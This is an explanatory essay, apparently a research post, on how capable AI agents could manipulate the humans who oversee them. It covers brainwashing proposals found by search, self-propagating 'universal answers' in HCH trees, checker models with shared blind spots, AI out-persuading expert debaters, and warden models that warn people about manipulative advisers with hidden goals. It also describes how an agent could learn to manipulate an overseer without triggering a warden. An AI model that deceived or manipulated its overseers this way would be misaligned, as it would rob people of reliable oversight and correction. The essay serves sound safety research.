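A capable search can find ways to mislead an overseer that ordinary trial and error would miss. One reader of Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents imagined putting a simulation of Hugh, the essay's human overseer, in a box, showing him a detailed description of every possible sequence of actions, and carrying out the one he rated highest. The reader expected the top-rated description to be one that brainwashed Hugh into approving it.

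Christiano replied that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences. If he rates single actions, the search looks for single actions that win his approval, which leaves less room for manipulation. He also pointed out that the harm comes from describing the sequence to Hugh, and that carrying it out need not have bad consequences.

Christiano's main answer was that Hugh should be smarter than the process that generates the proposals, which iterated amplification is meant to achieve. A weaker generator is less likely to construct an argument that deceives a stronger judge. But Christiano conceded that even a dumb generator will find proposals that Hugh misjudges if it searches far enough. If one proposal in a billion would fool Hugh, a search through a million random proposals has about a 0.1% chance of including one, while a search through 10 billion almost certainly includes several.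 Hugh's protection therefore depends on how much the agent searches as well as on how able he is, and nobody knows what fraction of proposals would actually fool him.

Another commenter worried about letting Hugh appoint a new overseer, because a manipulator would find it much easier to persuade him once to hand over control than to influence every later decision. The commenter suggested requiring an outside observer to approve any change, but doubted this would be enough, since an agent might manipulate the observer too.

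A reader of Google DeepMind's work argued that a good enough AI could predict a committee's verdict without the committee ever meeting, and that control by real people is more exposed to manipulation. Prediction does remove the agent's reason to threaten or bribe actual committee members. It gives less protection against a persuasive description, because an accurate prediction would include the description's effect on the committee.

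### A message that sways every copy

Copies of one person make persuasion more dangerous because an argument that convinces one of them will probably convince them all. In HCH, the worry is a "universal answer" that manipulates whoever reads it into repeating it. A copy near the bottom of the tree sends it to the copy above him, who is also convinced and passes it on, until it reaches Hugh.

A large tree has many places where such a message could enter. In the ten-level tree that cousin_it described, a billion copies work at the bottom. If each has a one in 100 million chance of coming across one, perhaps on a web page, ten copies will find one on average. A group of different people would be safer, because some of them would probably be unconvinced and could warn the rest.

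Christiano described reliability amplification as one of two parts of the problem of making a group of copies safe. It reduces the chance that an agent fails at random, for example by taking a majority vote among copies. Voting doesn't help against an answer that would convince every copy that read it.

Security amplification aims to make harmful messages harder to find. Paul Christiano's main proposal for this was meta-execution, which shows each copy only a small piece of a message. This would make attacks harder but not impossible.

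A filter could also check each message before a copy reads it. If the filter is another copy of Hugh, the message may convince that copy too. A different person or model would be better, as long as they don't share Hugh's weaknesses.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose Hugh uses five checkers, each of which misses 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they are identical and look at the same evidence, they all miss the same flaws, so together they still miss 20%.

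Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. If 15% of flaws are invisible to every checker, and each checker independently misses about 6% of the rest, then each again misses about 20% overall. Five checkers together would still miss 15% of the flaws, and so would five thousand, because adding copies can only reduce the errors they don't share.

Language models, even those from different companies, share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered incorrectly. Two related versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated direct relationship, did so 99.87% of the time. These pairs are extreme, but overall, more accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. As models improve, a second model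 may become less useful for catching the mistakes that remain.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160, which would make the models look worse than they were.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

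Hugh could therefore use different models to find disagreements instead of counting their votes. For nearly every wrong answer to those legal questions, at least one model would have flagged it. But models also flag right answers. If each of five models independently flagged 10% of sound contracts by mistake, 41% of those contracts would get at least one warning, and Hugh would have to investigate each warning.

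People can be useful checkers even when they are less accurate than an AI, because they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues argue that a team of people and AI may be harder to fool, since a trick that works on one may fail on the other. Xu and colleagues found that people and AI differed in recognising fraud and technical threats, which gives this some support, but neither study tested an AI that was trying to fool the team.

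### Short messages against a persuasive AI

Overseers have reason to worry about an AI that does try to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a text conversation moved people's views on British policy, on a 0-to-100 scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could earn cash prizes. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

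The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

This supports limiting how much an agent may write to its overseer. But the limit reduced the AI's effect only from about 14 points to about 10, and the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear how much a word limit would achieve alone. The AI's advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the topic, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0, so expertise offers only modest protection.

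Political opinions differ from ratings because there is often no correct answer, and an AI that changes someone's mind may have given them good reasons. But an agent could use the same ability to convince an overseer that a bad action was justified. In another of the experiments, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did, so AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say in a survey.

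Hugh could restrict messages much further by letting the assistant answer only "yes", "no" or "don't know". It could still give a false answer, but it couldn't build a persuasive argument for it. Hugh would then need another way to check the answer, and he would lose any explanation that might have taught him something. Google DeepMind's quotations are a useful compromise because they give the rater information without the AI's own argument. The fact-checker in that study wasn't trying to mislead the rater, but an assistant that was trying to mislead Hugh could still choose quotations from only one side.

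### A warden who warns the overseer

Another defence gives the person a second AI to watch for manipulation, without restricting what the agent writes. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls this second model a warden. It reads the conversation but not the agent's private reasoning. After each message it can warn the person privately, but it can't block anything.

The researchers tested wardens with 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI's advice. They chose between job candidates, business strategies and investment funds, and decided which files a coding agent could read. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund that paid the broker a high fee. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

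The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the manipulator, Gemini 3 Flash. Simulations with AI models in place of people gave a similar result. Manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Hugh may therefore not need an assistant as capable as the agent he is judging, since it may be easier to notice that someone is applying pressure than to work out the right answer.

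Wardens also made people suspicious of honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, people made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. This matters a great deal if manipulation is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations involved a manipulative AI, the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions in those and spoil about 850 good ones in the rest. Some of the spoiled decisions would do little harm. In the coding example, people who refused an honest request for access to a folder typically offered to share particular files instead. Hugh could also keep the warden for decisions where a mistake would be very serious.

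It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from what the warden writes. In the simulations, a model took the person's place, and telling it to be sceptical worked about as well as some of the wardens, though several wardens did better. Wachowiak and colleagues did not train the manipulator against the warden. An agent trained on the approval of an overseer with a warden would be rewarded for any manipulation the warden missed, so it might learn to manipulate the overseer without triggering a warning.
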